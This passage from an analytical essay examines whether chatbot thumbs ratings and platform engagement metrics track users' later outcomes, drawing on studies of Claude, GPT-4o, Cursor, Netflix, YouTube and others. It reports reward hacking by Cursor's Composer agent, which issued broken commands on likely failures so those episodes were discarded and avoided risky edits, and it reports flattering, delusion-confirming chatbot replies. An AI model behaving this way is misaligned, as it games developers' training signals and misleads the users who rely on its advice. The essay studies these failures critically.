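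A label based on practice scores would have wrongly ranked the standard chatbot above no AI. But it would have ranked the tutor above the standard chatbot, which matches the exam results. Developers mostly use preference labels to choose between versions of an AI, so a signal that exaggerates the benefit of both could still pick the better one. With only two systems to compare, the match between practice and exam rankings may be luck.

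The video annotation study tested people without AI after a longer period of use. After two to three weeks with the cautious AI, people worked more slowly by hand than those who had never had AI, and novices accounted for most of the difference. People who had used the eager AI were as fast as those who had never had AI. Xu and colleagues think the cautious system may have taught people to accept its missed faces as good enough. In both studies, the harm depended on how the AI helped, and the versions that produced the largest gains during use did no detectable harm to later speed or exam scores.

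## Ratings of deployed chatbots before and after users act

Most people in the studies above knew they were taking part in research, and many discussed topics the researchers had chosen. Companies that run chatbots have millions of conversations from ordinary use. But they normally see only what users type, so they don't learn how the chatbot's advice turned out unless a user comes back and mentions it.

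### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For example, if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, the conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs, whether or not the user took the reply seriously. They then looked in the same conversation for signs of "actualized" distortion, meaning distortion that had occurred. The typical sign of distorted beliefs was that a user adopted a false belief and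 acted on it, perhaps by ending a relationship. The sign of distorted actions was often regret, as when users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on the potential for each kind of distortion, and checked for actual distortion only where that potential was moderate or severe.

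Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The last two rows of the table compare the share of thumbs-up ratings with the sample average.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion | 0.076% | About 0.05% | About 0.02% |
| Signs that distortion had occurred | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
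| Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual distortion | Above average | Below average | Below average |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

A regretted action usually shows up only if the user returns to the conversation and says so. Suppose a woman sends her sister an angry message that Claude wrote, and the two stop speaking. If she never returns to that conversation, or complains only in a new one, the original transcript looks like a success. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow users across conversations, and they think their figures are probably too low as a result.

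This also makes it risky to compare the two rates. Someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory may stay in the conversation to elaborate on it, whereas someone who has sent a message has often finished with the chatbot. False beliefs could therefore appear more common than regretted actions just because they are easier to detect.

Classification errors could push the figures up instead. Claude had to judge whether a belief was false from the user's side alone, and someone who thinks an ex-partner is stalking them may be right. Opus 4.5 checked for distorted actions in only about 0.9% of conversations, so a false alarm in one of every 50 of those would produce the whole 0.018%. Over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

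### What the thumbs ratings can show

Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with potential for distortion, and the pattern was similar across topics. Participants in the sycophancy experiments also preferred the flattering chatbot when researchers assigned it at random, so the preference is probably real. But Sharma and colleagues can't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

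The lower ratings for distorted actions are harder to interpret. Anthropic writes in its summary that users tend to rate these exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them. But the two rows describe different conversations, not the same ones before and after people acted, and regret helped determine which conversations went into the bottom row. That row includes users who wrote things like "you made me do stupid things", who were always likely to press thumbs-down, and it probably leaves out users who sent Claude's message and were glad they did. The drop therefore can't show how acting on advice changes ratings in general. The result for value judgments may also rest on few conversations, since the much larger December sample contained no actual cases.

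The result for beliefs is more informative because it depends less on regret. In the December sample, some people who had acted on false beliefs had lost money or damaged their relationships, and most of them still held those beliefs. In the rated sample, approval of such conversations was above average. A follow-up rating would probably have missed the problem too, because these users were unaware of it.

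Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model has the same bias as the thumbs ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad replies, such as asking Claude to settle a moral question for the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They picked the answers that scored highest with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment. The reward model did not strongly favour such answers, though the thumbs ratings might suggest it would, and it did not filter them out either.

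### Asking for a second rating

BITE, a browser extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, requests follow-up ratings without waiting for users to return to the chatbot. It sorts each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into a topic, such as travel, shopping or homework, and asks for an immediate rating if it is tracking that topic. When the user later opens an email in Gmail on the same topic, BITE divides the number of distinct words that the email and the conversation share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If the result is above 0.5, it asks for a follow-up rating.

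The rule is simple enough to run in a browser, but it must miss many matches. An email with 50 different words can never match a conversation with 300, because even if the conversation contained all 50, the result would be 0.17. BITE also misses any conversation in a phone app. The model that sorts conversations by topic was right for 77% of 200 test conversations.

In a two-week trial with eight people, BITE recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them.

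| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Over 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Over 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, even though ratings fell 29 times and never rose, which would be overwhelming evidence of a decline if the ratings were independent. The usual approximation gives 0.068 if the test compares each person's average and only four people's averages changed, all downwards. If Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran the test this way, the sample is eight people, not 71 conversations. With five measures, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck could be as high as one in four.

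The trial shows that a tool like this can collect follow-up ratings in everyday use, but it doesn't show how often people change their minds. Five of the eight participants were students, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. Nobody gave a second rating without a matching email, so we can't separate the effect of acting on an answer from the effects of time or of answering the same questions twice. One participant said the repeated surveys made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, which alone could have lowered her ratings.

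The interviews give a better idea of why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading papers on the subject. Both had checked the facts, which is often possible long before any outcome is known.

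### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had only immediate signals when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. In its longer account, OpenAI describes the use of thumbs ratings as one of several changes that had each looked beneficial. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they used the product. This was a poor way to catch sycophancy, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also earn them in a test. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users who liked the model over the expert testers who had doubts.

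OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had led it to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a longer account a few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. These changes are sensible, but none of them measures what happens to users later. Long-term satisfaction might not have revealed the problem either. In the three-week American trial, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful, although they ended up no better off.

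### Training on what users do later

Some developers choose immediate signals that seem to predict later behaviour. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta chose "love" reactions as a signal for its chatbot partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using it. When the share of love reactions on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

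Meta then trained two versions of a model on these reactions and tested them on randomly assigned users. The version with more weight on the reactions received 28% more of them, but its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%. It also said goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Messages with that word were twice as likely to get a "love" reaction because people tend to give one at the end of a conversation. The researchers do not report whether the new versions kept more users. They had shown that the reactions predicted retention across users, but not that training a model to get more reactions would improve retention.

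The method in *Learning through Discernment* uses replies from users instead, and treats silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort as unclear. A reply can show that an answer ignored an instruction, as in an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* where the user has to repeat that he wanted only a yes or no. But replies seldom show whether an answer helped the user.

Programming tools can observe more, because the user's work stays in the same product. The quickest signal is whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete on this. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

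$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The benefit was mostly that fewer unwanted ones interrupted them.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent Cloud that records the code on either side of the cursor when a model makes a suggestion. The system waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then takes whatever now fills the gap. A language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the completion model learns to produce it. This raised the acceptance rate for suggestions from 25.7% to 35.7%.

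Programmers leave bugs behind and sometimes switch files before they have finished, so Dong and colleagues overstate when they call the code left behind "irrefutable ground truth". The reported improvement is also in acceptance, which did not track performance in the older study of 243 programmers.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from how users respond to its work, usually within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that after this training, its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They don't specify how long an edit had to remain to be counted. GitHub tracks something similar for its Copilot assistant and reports, in *The road to better completions*, a 20% rise in the number of characters programmers accepted and kept.

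Composer also learned to exploit the signal. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. The second problem would affect any measure of whether edits survive, because such a measure doesn't count the edits that users needed and never got.

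Keeping generated code is closer to a downstream outcome than giving it a thumbs-up, because the programmer has had some chance to read and try it. But programmers also keep code they haven't checked, and delete good code when their plans change. Better evidence would be whether the code passes its tests, gets into a finished product and runs for months without trouble. The coding tool's developer may not have this information, but the programmer's employer often does.

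### Who can link conversations to later records

Advice is easiest to link to results when one organisation holds records of both. Penda did, because AI Consult ran inside its patient record system, and a bank that offered its own chatbot would too. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't know whether a user recovered from an illness or fell into debt, so it would need to get the records from someone else and match them to the right user.

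Employers can already do some of this tracking. GitHub gives companies a dashboard with 28 days of aggregated data on how their staff use Copilot, including the share of suggestions they accept. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports Copilot use for each user and counts the code changes that staff propose and merge. An employer could use such data to see whether heavy users finish more work. But those people may have been more productive anyway, and usage data don't show which answers helped. Staff may also find it hard to refuse this monitoring.

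Privacy protections can rule out follow-up. When Claude users press a thumbs button, they share the full conversation anonymously, so Anthropic presumably can't ask them a month later what happened. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used rated ones to study trends. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

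BITE asks for consent in stages. After a user agrees to take part, it records the sites they visit, with times and page titles, on their own computer. When it requests a follow-up rating, it shows the period between the conversation and the email and asks whether the user will share the relevant browsing from that period, which they can refuse each time. Most participants were comfortable with this, although three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

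Asking people for their records later makes clear what they are agreeing to share, but by then they may know how the advice turned out. If they refuse more often after an embarrassing failure, the shared records will make the chatbot look better than it is. Asking at the start avoids this bias, but people must then agree to share records of things that haven't happened yet. A study could ask at the start, let people withdraw later, and report how many did.

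The user's consent doesn't cover everyone involved. BITE reads emails that other people wrote, and someone who asks for help with a failing relationship will probably describe a partner who hasn't consented.

Neither BITE nor the Claude study used health or bank records, which are more sensitive than browsing history. The most practical way to use such records is probably a randomised trial whose participants agree in advance to have their records linked. The hospital or bank could match the records itself and return only group results, so the chatbot company would never see individual records. Randomisation would also solve the attribution problem, which linked records alone cannot.

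## Short-term signals and long-term measures in recommender systems

Chatbot companies rarely find out what users did with an answer, but video and social media platforms see the same people return. A platform can change the recommendations for a random group of users and check months later whether they visit as often as everyone else. Platforms have therefore collected a lot of evidence on how well early signals predict later ones. The later signal is nearly always retention, so most of this evidence shows what keeps people using a product and doesn't show whether the product is good for them.

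### From clicks to watch time and surveys

A feed usually ranks items by a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that a user will click on an item, like it or comment on it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where experts from seven large platforms and several universities compared what they knew about choosing these signals. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

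Clicks are a poor signal for ranking because a misleading thumbnail can attract them. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time, and reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. The workshop's experts had also found that, in general, signals that require some effort from the user, such as a long comment or a bookmark, predict retention better than a quick like.

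Watch time has problems too, since people sometimes watch things they wish they hadn't. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement, even from people who say afterwards that they didn't like them. Platforms have responded by adding surveys and item quality scores, which lower the ranking of content such as clickbait.

Using quality scores in ranking can reduce engagement at first and increase it later, so early results can favour the version that does worse in the long run. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher after three months.

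Sigerson and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some users worse results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, so they would have looked more engaged at first, but over time they came back less often.

### How a few survey answers become a score for every video

No platform can ask people about everything they watch. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers, mostly at Google, filled in the missing ratings on one large platform. The platform picks an item from a user's recent history and asks the user to rate it from 1 to 5. Only about 2% of people answer, so the platform gets just one rating for thousands of interactions.

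A model learns from these ratings to predict the chance $p$ that a given user would rate a given item 4 or 5. It uses the item, its creator, how long the user spent on it and what the user had watched before. The model can then estimate $p$ for every item that anyone has watched, and the platform trains its recommender with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} E \times p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

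where $E$ is the usual reward for engagement. Suppose $E$ is minutes watched. A video that holds someone for 12 minutes would normally beat one that holds them for 10. But if the chances of a good rating are 0.6 and 0.9, the longer view now earns nothing and the shorter one earns 9.

In a live test of over a month, this reward increased five-star ratings by 0.48% and reduced one- and two-star ratings by 1.89%, compared with a reward for engagement alone. Users also dismissed 3.03% fewer items, although the system had not trained on dismissals. These effects are small, but the researchers changed only one of several systems that propose items for the feed. They do not report whether retention changed.

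People are probably more likely to answer a survey about something they enjoyed. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that most answers were favourable, which could lead the model to predict that everything is satisfying. They therefore gave the unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight in training, but this can't recover the opinions of the 98% who didn't answer.

The predictions are also imprecise. One platform at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. They are a poor guide to whether a particular person liked a particular video, but averaging them over millions of recommendations can still show that people tend to regret a certain kind of video.

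The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Several experts had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Others said that few people choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also choose questions partly by checking whether the answers agree with measures they already trust. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

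*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a more recent system from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Under 2% of those questions get a click, so the system receives an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. A separate part of the model learns only from the survey, so that data on clicks and watch time doesn't drown out these answers. A method adapted from training language models on preference pairs then moves the main ranking towards the videos that people said satisfied them.

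Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app:

| Change compared with the existing system | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and use rose together, which is encouraging. But the system had trained on answers to the same question, so the first two rows aren't independent evidence that people were better off. A week is also too short to show a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years. Li and colleagues had checked the survey by showing that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual. This is a weak check, because the survey was meant to correct mistakes in those same engagement signals.

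### Google's experiments with advertisements

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes long experiments with advertisements on Google's search pages. They studied "ads blindness", in which people who see too many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. An ordinary test misses this effect because showing more advertisements raises revenue immediately, before users have learned to ignore them.

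Hohnhold and colleagues separated the learning from the immediate effect by showing two random groups of users different advertisements for a long period and then showing both groups the same ones. Any difference in click rates in the second period had to come from what users had learned in the first. The researchers then related the learned effects to measures available in a short test, so that Google could estimate the long-term effect of a change without waiting for it.

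Suppose extra advertisements immediately raise revenue by 5%, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original level, a loss of 3.4%. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google halved advertising on mobile devices because of this research.

The learning was slow. Sigerson and colleagues note that the effects at Google were still growing after many weeks, and that at the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Google's decision probably pleased its users, but the experiments measured clicks and revenue, so they can't show how much users benefited.

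### Early behaviour that predicts later visits

Platforms can also search their records for early behaviour that predicts retention. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studied two million people who rarely visited a large Google platform. Five months later, 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors. The researchers tried to predict who would do so from each person's behaviour in the first four weeks, including how varied their viewing was, how often they repeated items, and how soon they returned to the home page.

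Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to about 61% when both people had started with similar amounts of viewing. The most consistent predictors were variety and quick returns to the home page.

This was only a correlation, and people with broad interests may simply be more likely to take up a new habit. So Wang and colleagues changed the recommender to encourage variety and tested it on live users. They measured variety as entropy, $D = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a person's viewing that goes to topic $i$. They then multiplied the usual reward for an item by $e^{5\Delta D}$, where $\Delta D$ is the change in $D$ that the item causes.

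If someone has watched five cooking videos and five football videos, $D$ is 0.69. A gardening video would raise $D$ to 0.93 and multiply the reward by about 3.3. A sixth cooking video would lower $D$ slightly and multiply the reward by 0.98. The recommender therefore learns to suggest new topics, but only ones that people watch, because an unwatched video earns no reward to multiply.

Visits and a measure of overall enjoyment both rose in the live test, and the gains grew as the test went on. This is much better evidence than the original correlation, and Meta's work on "love" reactions lacks this step.

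A surrogate that works on one platform may not work on another. In the system described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), deliberately increasing variety had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. The designers instead used people's returns to saved items as their early signal, and retention improved in a test on 24 million users.

*Impatient Bandits* (Ciosek et al., 2025) describes how Spotify's researchers used early signals without relying on them permanently. They wanted to recommend podcasts that people would listen to repeatedly over two months. This is a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against using those that have done well. Waiting two months for each result would make learning very slow, but rewarding the first play would favour shows that people try once and abandon.

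The algorithm instead estimates each show's two-month result and updates the estimate as listeners' behaviour comes in. Suppose that people who return to a show in its second week typically listen on 12 days over the two months, and people who don't return listen on 2. If 30% of a new show's listeners return, its estimate after two weeks is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 days. Because the estimate is uncertain, the algorithm keeps offering the show to some people in case the true result is higher. By the end of the two months, the actual result has replaced the estimate. In an A/B test, this did better than relying on short-term signals or waiting for the full result.

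A chatbot developer could do the same with follow-up data, for example by updating an estimate of pain at twelve weeks as reports arrive at one, four and eight weeks. A thumbs-up has no later results to correct it.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies with many past experiments can ask directly which early measure would have led to the best decisions. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of an early measure, or proxy, as the correlation between a change's measured effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome:

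$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/v}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, $v$ measures how much the true effect on the proxy varies between changes, and $\sigma^2$ measures the random error in estimating that effect from a single experiment. With ten times as many users, $\sigma^2$ is a tenth as large.

Suppose a platform is choosing between two proxies for visits six months later. Days active in the first week aligns closely with the outcome ($\rho = 0.8$) but is noisy, with $\sigma^2/v = 8$ in an experiment on a million users. Watch time aligns less closely ($\rho = 0.4$) but responds more clearly to changes, with $\sigma^2/v = 0.5$.

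| Proxy | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Days active | 0.8 / √9 = 0.27 | 0.8 / √1.8 = 0.60 |
| Watch time | 0.4 / √1.5 = 0.33 | 0.4 / √1.05 = 0.39 |

Watch time is the better proxy in the smaller experiment, while days active is better in the larger one. A developer therefore can't choose one early signal as the best for every experiment, even if the users and the product stay the same.

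Tripuraneni and colleagues saw this trade-off in 307 real experiments on a recommender system, each with about one million to a hundred million users. One proxy rarely contradicted the long-term metric but gave a clear result in only 6% of experiments. Another gave a clear result in 37% but predicted the long-term metric less reliably. A weighted combination whose weights depended on the size of the experiment had the highest quality, at 0.30.

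A correlation of 0.30 is fairly low. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy gives the right direction about 60% of the time. Many of its mistakes will be about changes that have almost no effect, so it is more useful than 60% suggests. Still, this was the best result from hundreds of experiments, each with at least hundreds of thousands of users per group, on a platform that could measure its long-term outcome automatically.

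Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will have higher watch time and more visits later, even if the change being tested did nothing. In a synthetic example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects on proxy and outcome have a correlation of only 0.2, but the random errors have twice the variance and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53. Uncorrelated random errors make a proxy look worse, so an analyst who corrected only for those would push the estimate further from the truth.

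Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy: split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The true effect is the same in both halves, but their random errors are independent. AI developers would need to do the same with ratings and outcomes.

Teams can also make a good proxy less reliable by optimizing for it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did.

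### Netflix's test of the surrogate index

The surrogate index combines early measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. In one large test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*) examined whether it leads to the right decisions about 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from its first 14 days of data, then compared the prediction with the measured effect.

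The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but most of the agreement was about versions that made no clear difference. The 63-day data showed no significant effect for about 79% of versions, so somebody who had ignored the data and always predicted "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. (The reported figures don't quite fit together. Only about 13.5% of the predictions were significant, compared with 21% of the direct results, so the two could have agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.)

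Looking only at the versions that Netflix would have wanted to launch is more informative. For every 100 versions with a significant benefit after 63 days, Netflix would have launched 65 and missed 35 by following the index. It would also have launched about 17 others that had no significant benefit. It would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful in the 63-day data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good versions is acceptable, because two-week tests free up capacity for more tests. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find the same number of improvements, and it could run up to four times as many. This assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas left to test and that running another experiment takes almost no extra resources.

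The test was easier than most uses of a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues predicted the average of a daily measure over 63 days from the same measure over the first 14, so they had already observed 22% of the days in the outcome. Effects on retention elsewhere can take longer to develop. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to show half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test would show only 28% of it.

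Netflix has since gone beyond simple early readings of the outcome. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) explains how Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch, by estimating the total long-term gain each would have produced. By the time they wrote, Netflix had computed the winning metric for 257 tests. A chatbot developer could compare labels the same way, by estimating how much users' health or income would have improved if past launches had followed each label. Nobody appears to have the past experiments this would require.

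### Whether people want what keeps them coming back

Wang and colleagues treat more frequent visits as the sign of a better experience. This is reasonable up to a point, since people usually stop using products that waste their time. But people also keep using products out of habit, because their friends are there, or because they never change a setting. When Instagram let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. These rates are so different that at least one of them is a poor guide to what people want.

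Smitha Milli and colleagues compared behaviour with stated preferences more directly in an audit of Twitter in early 2023. They asked about 800 users about tweets the site's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed. Overall, people were slightly happier with the algorithm's choices. But they did not prefer the political tweets it chose, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Milli, report a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in how much people wanted to see such tweets.

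The algorithm did reasonably well on average but worse on a subject where anger attracts replies. Measuring only average satisfaction would have hidden this, and a developer checking a chatbot's labels could make the same mistake by pooling coding questions with conversations about marital arguments. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking by stated preferences would reduce angry and hostile tweets but might show people fewer tweets from their political opponents. That would be a drawback if hearing from opponents is good for people or for society.

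The audit's questions were about tweets, not about users' lives. To find out whether continued use of social media benefits people, researchers have paid randomly chosen users to stop. In 2025 Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported two experiments, run before the 2020 US election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

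These effects are small, and people get things from social media that a mood score leaves out, such as news and contact with friends. Participants also knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers. But the people who kept using the apps felt slightly worse on average, which is a problem for treating retention as a measure of benefit. In an earlier experiment with Facebook alone (Allcott et al., 2020), people who had stopped for four weeks used it about a fifth less once they were free to return. A platform's dashboard would show that drop as a loss, but the lower use may be closer to what those people wanted.

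Changing the ranking has had even less effect on well-being than removing the whole app. Cunningham and colleagues report that large ranking changes have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 after changing its feed to favour interactions between friends and family. General well-being did not differ between people with the new feed and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Hiding likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% but did not affect general well-being.

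Such results rule out large effects but not small ones. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 16/0.05² = 6,400 people in each group, and a difference of 0.02 takes 40,000. An effect may also be concentrated in a few people. A feed full of diet videos is harmless for most viewers but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and that harm would barely change an average over everyone. These experiments also can't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because they change the feed only for individuals while publishers keep writing for the ranking everybody else sees.

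Narrower outcomes are easier to change. In an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, without the company's help. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules made them feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of these posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time. Ten days is too short to show whether such changes eventually affect well-being.

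One platform at the workshop had similarly found in its own tests that it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but that general well-being was very hard to improve. A chatbot developer would also have a better chance of detecting whether careful answers about sleep improve users' sleep than whether they improve users' general well-being.

### From feeds to chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a version of the platforms' problem when they introduce a new model or new standing instructions, as platforms do when they introduce a new ranking algorithm. The statistical methods carry over with little change. A large chatbot company can assign versions to users at random as easily as a video service can, and some platforms run more than 100,000 experiments a year.

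Measuring an outcome such as recovery from illness is much more expensive than measuring visits to a platform. A platform records visits automatically, so following a million users for six months costs it little more than following a hundred. A chatbot company that wanted to learn which labels predict recovery would have to ask people or obtain their records. One hundred experiments, fewer than Tripuraneni and colleagues used, would require two million follow-ups if each experiment had two groups of 10,000 people.

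The workshop's experts had trouble finding a better short-term signal than an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself. For the man with back pain, that would be his pain after one week rather than his rating of the answer.

A feed also affects people through thousands of small recommendations, so an average fairly describes its effect on most users. A chatbot may give someone a single piece of advice that matters, about a medicine or a resignation letter. A bad answer could cause rare but large harm, which average retention is least likely to reveal, especially if the person harmed keeps using the chatbot for everything else.

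Retention is harder to interpret for a chatbot, because a good answer can remove the reason to come back. But someone with a half-working solution to a tax problem may return five times, like the Bing users who kept rewording their searches. In the four-week trial of warmer chatbots, wanting to come back was not a reliable sign of benefit either. A company could treat a return visit about a new problem as a better sign than one about the same problem, but it would still need to check that distinction against outcomes.

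Academic researchers have built something close to the necessary test for news. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe POPROX, a service that has sent subscribers a personalised newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Subscribers have agreed to take part in research, so other academics can test new recommenders on them and survey them about the results. Higley and colleagues admit that the need to keep subscribers puts them under some of the same pressures as a commercial service. A chatbot service run on this model could assign versions at random and ask users months later about their sleep, debts or work, but its operators would have to resist judging the versions by how many users each one retained.

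## What outcomes leave out of a user's interests

A user who takes an assistant's advice could sleep better, owe less and earn more, and still have good reason to regret asking. The assistant may have lied to her, or the better-paid job may leave her no time with her children. Checking labels against outcomes assumes that outcomes are the better guide to what is good for her. They often are, but people give different reasons for this, and those reasons support different conclusions when a label and an outcome conflict.

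### Three views of the standard

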